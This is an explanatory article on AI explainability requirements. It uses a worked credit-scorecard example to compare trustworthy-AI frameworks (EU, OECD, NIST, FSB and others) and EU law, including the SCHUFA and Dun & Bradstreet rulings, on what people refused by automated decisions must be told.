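# Explainability requirements in trustworthy AI frameworks, and whether explanations give people understanding

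## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give people reasons for an AI system's outputs in a form they can use. Most lists of what makes AI trustworthy include it, along with accuracy, privacy and fairness, and the research field devoted to it is called explainable AI, or XAI. The demand for explainability grew as organisations began to use AI in decisions about people. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as examples. It identifies two motives for the demand: laws that require organisations to inform people about the reasoning behind a decision, and the wish for systems that people can trust. An affected person is someone about whom an organisation makes such a decision with the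 help of AI.

### A refused loan application

A model is a rule for turning facts about a new case into an output. The facts are called inputs, or features. A computer usually works out the rule from past cases.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, each a plain yes or no: low income, high card use (the applicant owes a large part of what her credit cards allow) and a short credit history. Everybody starts with 700 points. Low income costs 40 points, high card use 30 and a short history 20, and an applicant who combines low income with high card use loses another 30. The lender approves any score of 650 or more, so 650 is the decision threshold. In symbols, where L, C and H stand for the three marks and each is 1 if the mark applies and 0 if it does not:

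score = 700 − 40L − 30C − 20H − 30LC

One applicant has all three marks against her. Her score is 700 − 40 − 30 − 20 − 30 = 580, and the lender rejects her application.

The last deduction is what statisticians call an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. A low income reduces this applicant's score by 70 points rather than 40, because with a sufficient income she would also avoid the joint penalty. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, so one table can show how the model scores every kind.

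| Marks against the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | Approved |
| Short history | 680 | Approved |
| High card use | 670 | Approved |
| Low income | 660 | Approved |
| High card use, short history | 650 | Approved |
| Low income, short history | 640 | Refused |
| Low income, high card use | 600 | Refused |
| All three | 580 | Refused |

The lender refuses exactly those applicants who have a low income and at least one other mark. This follows from the deductions, but few people would see it by looking at them.

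A model's output can also differ from the organisation's decision. The scorecard yields a number, and the lender's threshold turns that number into a refusal. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that real systems may combine several models and usually add business rules such as blacklists. If a blacklist had stopped this application, even a perfect account of the scorecard would not have explained the refusal.

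### Interpretable and opaque models

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Anyone can check the 580 by hand. An opaque model is one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow, because of its size, its form or secrecy. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of small decision trees on each case. A person can read any one of the trees, but nobody can follow all of them together. A deep neural network is even harder to follow, because it passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic in which no single number has to correspond to anything like "low income".

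Secrecy can make even the simplest model opaque to the people it scores. In 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a scorecard much like the lender's but longer. It has twelve criteria, each worth a number of points, and a consumer can add up her own score on a scale from 100 to 999. According to PwC Legal, the twelve criteria replace about 250 data points, and a person with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA advertises it as "the world's first completely transparent score". But SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25 percent of companies have moved to it from the older industry scores, with around half of all customers expected to use it by the end of 2026. ntv's *Bericht* (2026), a German news story of 30 September, reports that the bureau also works with scores that consumers cannot see.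 Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, though SCHUFA rejects the criticism that its new score lacks transparency. A consumer may therefore add up her points correctly and still not know which numbers her lender looked at.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes transparency as openness about how people design, train, validate and deploy a system. Interpretability is a quality of the model's own form, which, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), lets people reason about the model without auxiliary tools. Explainability concerns the reasons that reach people and what they can do with them. A system can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a lender could publish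 every number inside a neural network, which would be very transparent, but no applicant would be able to follow it.

Writers on the subject do not keep to these meanings. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, observe that researchers often use all three words interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three incompatible views of how interpretability and explainability relate: that an interpretable model is explainable by default, roughly the reverse, and that the words are synonyms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) was corrected after publication for swapping the two terms when presenting another scholar's taxonomy, and for crediting two further scholars with a definition of the wrong term. Official definitions also differ, so the meaning of a requirement for "transparency" or "explainability" depends on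 the definition that accompanies it.

### Where explanations come from

A local explanation, such as the sum that ends in 580, explains one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. An example is the finding that the lender refuses people with a low income and at least one other mark. Phillips and colleagues note that an interpretable model is itself the global explanation. Working through the model for one applicant gives the local explanation.

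Opaque models need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Often the method doesn't look inside the model, but feeds it chosen inputs and records the outputs. Two common forms are feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ to change the decision. Martens and colleagues see an irony in answering the complexity of one technical system by adding another. Because the explanation is produced separately from the model, it can also be wrong about how the model reached its output.

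Early AI had less need of this. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, worked from written rules, so its explanation facility could point to the rules behind a recommendation. But Swartout argued in 1983 that explaining what a program does is a separate task from justifying why that behaviour is appropriate, as *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Neural networks had no explicit rules to show, and in 1996 Craven and Shavlik tried to recover some by extracting readable decision trees from trained networks. Much more research followed the rise of deep learning. The term XAI is usually traced to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the two best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, which can put an explanation into fluent prose and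 answer questions about it.

### Three questions about any explanation

An explanation of an AI decision raises three questions: whether it is true of the model, whether the recipient understands it, and whether she can use it. People easily mistake these questions for one another, which causes much confusion about explainability.

Under the first principle set out by Phillips and colleagues, a system counts as explainable if it supplies some evidence or reason, even one that is incorrect or unintelligible. Intelligibility and correctness are two further principles, and a system can meet either without the other. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest article by academics on the OECD's AI site, warns that accurate explanations fail if their audience can neither understand nor act on them.

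Faithfulness, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is the degree to which an explanation correctly represents how the model behaves. It doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. If the lender recorded the applicant's income wrongly, "your low income lost you 70 points" is faithful to the model even though it is false about her. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and the scorecard answers only the first question.

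Suppose the lender sends the applicant the formula. No explanation could be more faithful, since the formula is the model, but it won't help her understand the decision if she can't read algebra. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) makes the same point about post-hoc methods, whose output may describe a model accurately and still make no sense to people without a grounding in AI.

Or suppose the lender tells her that her employment is too unstable. She understands this at once, but it is false, because the scorecard has no employment feature. Martens and colleagues give an explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it as an example of an unfaithful explanation. If she got a permanent contract at the same pay, she would still score 580.

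A harder case is the one lenders are likely to produce in practice: a short list of reasons. "Low income, high card use, short credit history" is true as far as it goes, and every word of it is familiar. But does she understand the decision? Understanding, as distinct from recognising the words, is a grasp of how things depend on one another that lets a person predict, correct and reason about new cases. Ask her whether paying off her cards would get her the loan, and the list gives her no way to tell. (It would not. She would score 640.)

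Something like this seems to have happened with SCHUFA's disclosed scorecard. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on accounts that people gave to advice centres between March and May 2026. One man complained that consumers could not see which factors had changed their rating or how to improve it. Others asked SCHUFA and got general remarks about the procedure. The federation selected conspicuous cases and says they cannot establish how common the problem is, but they show that publishing a simple model does not guarantee that people can understand their own result.

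An applicant can also fully understand a true explanation and still be stuck. Suppose her low income is a fixed pension, and the lender goes through the table with her until she can predict every row. She now knows that she can get approved only by clearing her card debt and waiting for her credit history to lengthen. Together, these would bring her to 660, perhaps years after she needed the money.

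Conversely, a false explanation can help her get the loan. Suppose the lender tells her that it refuses everyone who combines high card use with a short history. This is false, because such a person with a sufficient income scores 650 and gets the loan. If she believes the lender, pays off her cards and waits, she still reaches the same 660 and the lender approves her. But her false belief would lead her to give the next applicant bad advice.

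People can use an explanation for two different aims, recourse and contestability. Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision in future. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision already made was wrong and that the decision-maker should revoke it. If a lender has the wrong income on file for an applicant, advice on earning more is irrelevant. She needs to know which figure the lender used and where it came from.

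People also ask for a justification, which no description of a model can supply. A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system to make it, is right by legal or moral standards. One consumer in vzbv's collection, on learning that a house move could affect the score, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" That person had been told how the score worked and wanted to know why it should work that way.

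### Who asks for explanations

What counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it. Hummel and colleagues adopt a list of five groups: developers, deployers (the organisations that put a system to use), regulators, users and affected parties.

Developers want to find faults, and *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives quality assurance as their main motive. The developer of the lender's scorecard might ask whether the joint penalty reflects real defaults or a quirk in old data. Supervisors (regulators and auditors) ask whether the system meets the rules that apply to it. A single refusal is weak evidence of that, so an explanation of how the system works overall is more useful to them. Professional users, such as a loan officer who sees the score of 580, have to judge how far to rely on the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes this as forming appropriate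 trust, while the people whose lives the system affects want recourse or a way to contest its decisions. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists actions people may want to take after getting an explanation, including correcting data, requesting more information and consulting another person.

These interests sometimes conflict. Detail that helps a developer would overwhelm an applicant, and the explanation most useful to the applicant may reveal information the lender would prefer to keep private. Martens and colleagues note that telling someone "if your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved" gives away the bank's threshold.

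For a long time, at least, the people affected by AI decisions were the last to receive explanations of them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used explanation methods, found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Some executives wanted explainability because it was among their company's AI principles, and sometimes it "simply became a checkbox".

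## What trustworthy AI frameworks ask for

Governments, standards bodies and companies have published frameworks for trustworthy AI. Most of these frameworks include explainability, and most are voluntary. They differ on who should receive an explanation and what it should cover, and few include a check that the recipient understood it.

### The general frameworks

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group placed explainability under transparency, one of its seven requirements. It wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives, and that the explanation should be timely and fit the recipient's expertise. It also said organisations should explain how far the system shapes their decisions and why they use it. Where nobody can explain a particular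 output, the group accepted substitutes such as audits and records for tracing what happened.

The guidelines are voluntary. In 2020 the group added a checklist that organisations can use to check whether they explain decisions to users and continue to survey them about whether they understand. But a lender's "users" may be its loan officers, so it could meet both items without explaining decisions to applicants or surveying them.

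The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that sign up are politically but not legally committed to them. Under the 2024 text, those who build and run AI systems should give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand the output. They should also give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. The 2024 revision added "where feasible and useful" to the first of these duties.

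NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It sets out tasks for organisations, one of which is to explain, validate and document the model and to interpret its output in context. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability, in their 2022 AI vocabulary, as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Their technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, followed in 2025. It matches explanation methods to the aims of the people who want explanations, so it is more a guide to choosing a method than a test to pass.

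Some companies have written explainability into their own AI principles, which they can change whenever they like. IBM lists explainability as a pillar of its AI ethics, and SAP bases its policy on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which pairs explainability with transparency. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard calls it "intelligibility" and applies it to systems that inform decisions by or about people. Google's 2018 principles promised systems that would offer "relevant explanations" and a chance to appeal. The company's February 2025 rewrite commits to human oversight and feedback, but no longer to explanations or a chance to appeal.

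### NIST's four principles

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues drew up four principles for NIST that separate qualities most other frameworks treat as one. The principles apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

**Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Suppose the lender's refusal letter reads "Reason code E14", which stands for unstable employment in a manual that the applicant never sees. She can't understand the code, and it also misstates why the scorecard rejected her. The lender has still met the principle, because it gave a reason with the output. Phillips and colleagues defined the principle broadly so that it could cover many kinds of system, and they left quality to the other three. This works as long as all four are applied together, but a lender that claims explainability from this principle alone has promised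 only to give some reason, which may be unintelligible or false.

An explanation is **meaningful** if its intended recipient understands it. Their understanding depends on what they already know and what they want to find out, and it can change as they gain experience with the system. People can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. This puts refused applicants at a disadvantage, because they usually want to know why the lender did not approve them.

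**Explanation accuracy** means that an explanation faithfully reflects how the system works. In 2021, researchers were still developing ways to measure this, although they had long had standard measures of whether a system's decisions are correct.

**Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurred to identify, it should report the problem instead of naming a species.

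The lender's scorecard has no such safeguard. Suppose a well-paid applicant moved to the country last month and has no credit record there. She loses points only for her short history, so she scores 680 and the lender approves her. Her score looks as reliable as anyone else's, although the lender knows almost nothing about how she handles debt. The knowledge limits principle calls for the system to flag her case instead of scoring it, and this matters even though she was approved.

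Meaningfulness and accuracy can conflict. A detailed explanation, such as the full formula, may be accurate but useless to most people, while a short one may be clear but leave out much of what the system did. "We refused you because of your low income" is very clear but misleadingly incomplete, since an applicant whose only mark against them is low income scores 660 and gets the loan.

For the scorecard, an explanation can be both short and exactly right about every applicant: the lender refuses people who have a low income and at least one other mark. This is possible because the model is tiny. A large neural network may have no such explanation, and whoever writes one then has to decide what to leave out.

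Phillips and colleagues respond by allowing flexibility in how people measure accuracy. Their example is the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits forecasters' reasons for issuing it. Brevity is appropriate in the alert because people have to act quickly. It is harder to defend in a refusal letter, which the applicant has time to reread.

### Google's response to the draft

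Google (2020) objected mainly to the scope of the four principles in the draft, which seemed to imply that every AI system needs explaining and that every explanation should meet all four. Google wanted the principles to apply in proportion to a system's risks. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it, but Google said a more literal reading of the principles may be necessary for some systems, including those that review loan applications.

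The company also argued that the principles conflict with one another in large models. GPT-3, a language model released that year, has 175 billion weights, or adjustable numbers. An explanation that correctly reflected how they all combined would be incomprehensible, and computing one for every output would be infeasible. A meaningful explanation would have to simplify, so it might fail a literal test of accuracy.

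Google suggested two alternatives to explaining each output. One was a general description of what a system is for and where it fails, such as a "model card", a short document published with a model. The other was to have outsiders analyse the system after it caused harm. Both are useful to regulators and customers, but the refused applicant would not learn from either why she scored 580.

Google also warned that detailed explanations can expose trade secrets, a risk that Phillips and colleagues accept. In the scorecard example, eight applicants, one of each kind, could learn the lender's entire model by comparing their scores.

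Google builds large neural networks, so it had an interest in lenient requirements. Google's central point is still sound, and the final version is closer to it. The draft, as Google quoted it, called for reasons "for all outputs". The published principle covers "outputs and/or processes", and Phillips and colleagues write that some AI systems may not require explanations.

### Conflicting official definitions

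An organisation that wants to comply with an explainability requirement first has to find out what the word means. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found no commonly agreed definition and collected several official ones:

- US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs.
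- The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, has also defined it as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the system's decisions.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.
- The OECD's version concerns the people affected, who should be able to understand how the system reached its outcome.

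These definitions can lead to different judgments of the same lender. Suppose a lender keeps its scoring formula in a file that its analysts can read, but tells applicants only whether they got the loan. It does well on the OCC's definition but fails the OECD's. It might also fail the British one, unless somebody put the formula into plain words.

Sources also directly contradict each other on the related term "interpretability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" to mean why a model produced an output and "interpretability" to mean how it got there. They note that NIST's risk framework reverses these meanings. A bank that promised an "interpretable" model would be promising to reveal its inner workings under the first definition, but to tell users what the result means under NIST's.

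### What financial supervisors already required

Finance has the most developed guidance, partly because supervisors had rules for models before they had rules for AI. Banks have long used statistical models to price loans and calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bad model can therefore ruin a bank, and the controls against this are called "model risk management". Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that most financial authorities had not issued separate rules on AI, possibly because existing rules on governance, risk and consumer protection already covered the main themes.

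Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six model risk documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many provisions are hard to meet without it. Boards and senior managers have to understand the models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. People who did not build the model have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under the US guidance, the business staff who use it should also be able to question its assumptions when the results look odd.

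The lender's scorecard would pass easily, because an independent reviewer could ask why low income and high card use together carry a 30-point penalty, and someone could answer by looking up past defaults. A deep neural network may not contain any comparable item for the reviewer to ask about.

The rules are also stricter for riskier models, and complexity counts towards risk. Explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

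Third-party models make this harder. In a British survey, half the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies supplied it. Supervisors disagree about what firms should do in this situation. The US guidance lets banks adjust their checks and rely more on testing how outputs respond to inputs. Japan's guidance lets them work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and says firms must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

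All these rules mainly protect the bank and the financial system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the rules do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model. Even if the lender's board and reviewers understood the scorecard perfectly, the refused applicant might still receive a letter that gives no reason for the decision.

### Newer guidance for AI

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names and not on behalf of the BIS, suggest that supervisors could require critical decisions to use either a model that is explainable by design or sufficiently informative explanation methods, usually more than one because recipients need different things. Firms would set a standard of explainability for each use, and developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. Some models could be allowed to fall short of the standard if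 they performed clearly better and had safeguards, such as frequent testing, human oversight and a way to stop using them quickly. Supervisors would also need training, since even simple models can be hard to understand.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of July 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially those that affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer might use only simple models, use complex ones only to check and tune traditional ones, or combine a complex model with a post-hoc method such as SHAP. Where the risks are high or the post-hoc method has serious limits, the insurer could consider a simpler model instead.

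The IAIS also gives an example of what a customer might read: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30 percent and location at 20 percent. These figures leave 10 percent of the influence unexplained. A driver also couldn't use them to work out what she would pay if she moved house, which she might well want to know.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out twelve practices, the eighth of which concerns explainability and transparency. The FSB treats explainability as a matter of degree. It wants people to be able to understand which factors contribute to an output, how important each one is, and how these relationships vary with context. The last part seems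 to cover effects like the scorecard's joint penalty, which a list of reasons alone misses.

How much explainability a firm needs depends on what the system is used for. The FSB suggests that limited explainability may be acceptable in some fraud detection, while credit decisions may call for more. If a firm can't explain a system well, it should add other controls, such as tighter limits on its use, more testing or closer human oversight. If these don't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, it should consider a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

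The provisions on customers are less definite. Firms do not always have to disclose that they use AI. They may tell customers when AI could materially influence a decision about them and, "if applicable", about rights to an explanation or a challenge.

In July, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, urged the FSB to keep its practices to broad principles and not let the examples become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). The final version came out on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the twelve practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. The FSB also added material on transparency, documentation, AI agents and outside suppliers.

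National supervisors took a similar approach that autumn. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for 'responsible use' of AI* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore lets financial institutions adapt their practices to their risk profiles. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, contact with industry and the regulator's own AI testing schemes. The FCA published it in October and updated it on 1 December.

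### Who chooses the explanation?

The frameworks differ most in the people they have in mind and in who does the checking.

| Framework | Who should be able to understand | What the organisation explains | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | People affected, regulators and researchers, each at their own level | Decisions, and why the organisation uses the system | The organisation, by surveying users |
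| OECD | People affected by an output | Data, factors and logic, where feasible and useful | Nobody named |
| NIST's four principles, by Phillips and colleagues | The intended recipient | Outputs or processes | Nobody named |
| Model risk rules reviewed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Managers, reviewers and staff who use the model | The model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits | Independent reviewers, who test the model |
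| IAIS | Policyholders, auditors and supervisors, in different depth | Outcomes, especially those that affect consumers or solvency | Supervisors require the explanation |
| FSB | Staff, customers and authorities, according to their needs | How the system turns inputs into outputs | The firm |

The usual argument for requiring explanations is that trust depends on them. The EU expert group called explicability crucial to users' trust. Phillips and colleagues assume that, because so many people call for explainable systems, a system that can't give its reasons will probably lose some of their trust. That is plausible, but trust is a poor measure of an explanation. The applicant might find "unstable employment" convincing and trust the lender more for telling her, even though the reason is false.

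The FSB gives a better argument. It treats explainability as a means of holding someone accountable, judging whether a model is sound and complying with the law. On this view, an explanation is valuable because it lets people find out whether a system deserves their trust, so explanations matter less where people can check a system well by other means.

More seriously, the wording leaves much to the provider's judgement. In the consultation report, the FSB's practice on explainability is three sentences long and uses "appropriate" twice. The expert group asked for a "suitable" explanation, and the OECD asks for information "where feasible and useful". The organisation whose decision is in question will usually be the one to judge what is appropriate, suitable, feasible or useful.

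The lender could send the refused applicant her three marks, tell her that with a sufficient income she would have scored 650 and got the loan, or give her the formula. All three explanations are true, and the lender could defend any of them as appropriate. If she lives on a fixed pension, the letter about income is the least useful, because she can't change her income and the letter leaves out how she could qualify through her cards and credit history. A lender that would rather not hear from her again has an incentive to send that letter.

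The frameworks can be defended on the grounds that the right explanation depends on the audience and the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute named four factors that should determine how much explainability a model needs: what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters and how complex the model is. A rule that prescribed one method for every case would also become outdated, since researchers keep finding faults in existing methods and developing new ones.

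This is a good reason to vary explanations between audiences, but not to let the provider choose freely among explanations for the same audience or to leave the result untested. Project Noor may provide some outside checking. The BIS and authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia are building prototype tools to help supervisors examine banks' models themselves. The FSB describes the aim as verifying transparency and testing robustness, so supervisors could use the tools to detect a false account of a model, but not to find out whether an applicant had understood an accurate one.

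Supervisors can write firmer rules. The Emirati rule on third-party models has a clear condition and consequence, although it concerns only what the bank understands. A similar rule for applicants could require lenders to show that people they refuse can tell from the refusal letter alone whether paying off their credit cards would get them the loan.

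## What the law entitles affected people to be told

A lender can adopt a voluntary framework and still send a refused applicant a letter without reasons. The law entitles her to more, but how much depends on where she lives. In the EU, she may have three separate rights to an explanation. In the United States, a rule from the 1970s covers credit refusals.

The oldest of the EU rights comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to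 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers argued for years about whether those words give people a right to an explanation of their own case. The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and recitals do not create rights by themselves. Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have largely ended the argument.

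### SCHUFA: who owes the explanation

The earlier ruling concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, some years before it introduced its new scorecard. A lender refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it disclosed the number and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself and only supplied scores to the companies that did.

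The Court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the bureau that could explain the score would have no duty to do so, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

Suppose the lender had bought the applicant's score of 580 from a credit bureau and automatically refused everyone below 650. Under the SCHUFA ruling, she could demand an explanation from the bureau. It is less clear whether she could if a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence, because the Court did not say exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, points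 out that the ruling also did not settle how much the bureau has to tell her.

### A refused ten-euro phone contract

The Court answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a case about a phone contract worth ten euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator had turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that scores people's credit, had provided the assessment.

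CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

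That decision was final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already met its duty, even though the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She sued to have the decision enforced, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company must disclose.

The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
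- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores the same formula had produced for the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the company's account was accurate. The court had good reason to worry about accuracy, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay ten euros a month.

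In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice. It asked, among other things, what makes information "meaningful", whether a person must be able to check that the information is true, and what happens when a company claims that the information is a trade secret. The Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA, and the Vienna court then confirmed that its questions remained unanswered.

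### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of the result it reached in her case. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, concisely and in a form she could easily obtain and understand.

The Court reached this result partly by comparing translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR call for *useful* information, the Romanian version for *relevant* information, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance. The English "meaningful" can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot rely on the least demanding translation.

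The Court also connected the right to information in Article 15 to the right to contest an automated decision in Article 22, because a person can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. For that reason, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. Neither is concise and intelligible, even if it is perfectly faithful to the system. But a company can't avoid explaining a system by pointing out how complex it is.

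For the lender's scorecard, this probably means that sending the applicant only the formula would be risky, even though it is short for credit scoring. Explaining it in plain words would be much safer. The lender could tell her that it used her income, card balances and credit history, that all three counted against her, and that it refuses people who have a low income and at least one other mark against them. She would then know the principle behind the decision as well as the result.

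She might still need to know what counts as "high" card use. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that an explanation arguably has to cover how a company turns raw data into feature values and how it turns those values into a score. For example, if the lender marks card use as high whenever someone owes more than half of her limit, a person who owes 52 percent has a very different problem from one who owes 95 percent, but the mark alone would not show her which problem she has.

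The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment offers this as an example for the national court to consider. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is also cautious and says such information "could in particular be appropriate". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer law blog's analysis, presents it more firmly, as part of what people must be able to understand.

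The example is useful but leaves the lender a lot of freedom. "With a sufficient income, you would have scored 650 and got the loan" describes a change in the data that would have changed the result, but it does not show that the lender also used her credit history. The Court separately required that people be able to tell which of their personal data the company used, so a lender that wants to be safe should list the data and give more than one variation, including one the applicant could realistically make.

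The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a false explanation is unlawful. The Court also held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent CK, the company had to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list of other scores or give CK any comparable way to test the company's account. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check it for errors. She would probably need help from a regulator or a court to find out whether the company has described its model truthfully.

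### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of the information, if any, the affected person may see.

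The lender has a weak case for withholding an explanation but a reasonable one for withholding its formula. It can tell applicants that it refuses people with a low income and another mark against them without revealing how many points each mark carries. A regulator could decide that the applicant should learn the rule but that the lender may keep the exact points secret.

### Three European rights compared

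Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer really considers each application and is free to disagree with the score, the article doesn't apply to the officer's decision. Two newer laws apply more broadly.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires EU countries to apply new rules on consumer loans from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human also takes part. The applicant can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that refuses her the loan must also tell her without delay that it used automated processing and how she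 can contest the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people who face decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, which Annex III lists by use. These include systems for hiring, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are also included.

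| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
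| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the processing, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
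| What the person can do next | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Ask for a review of the assessment and the decision | Complain to a supervisory authority under Article 85 |

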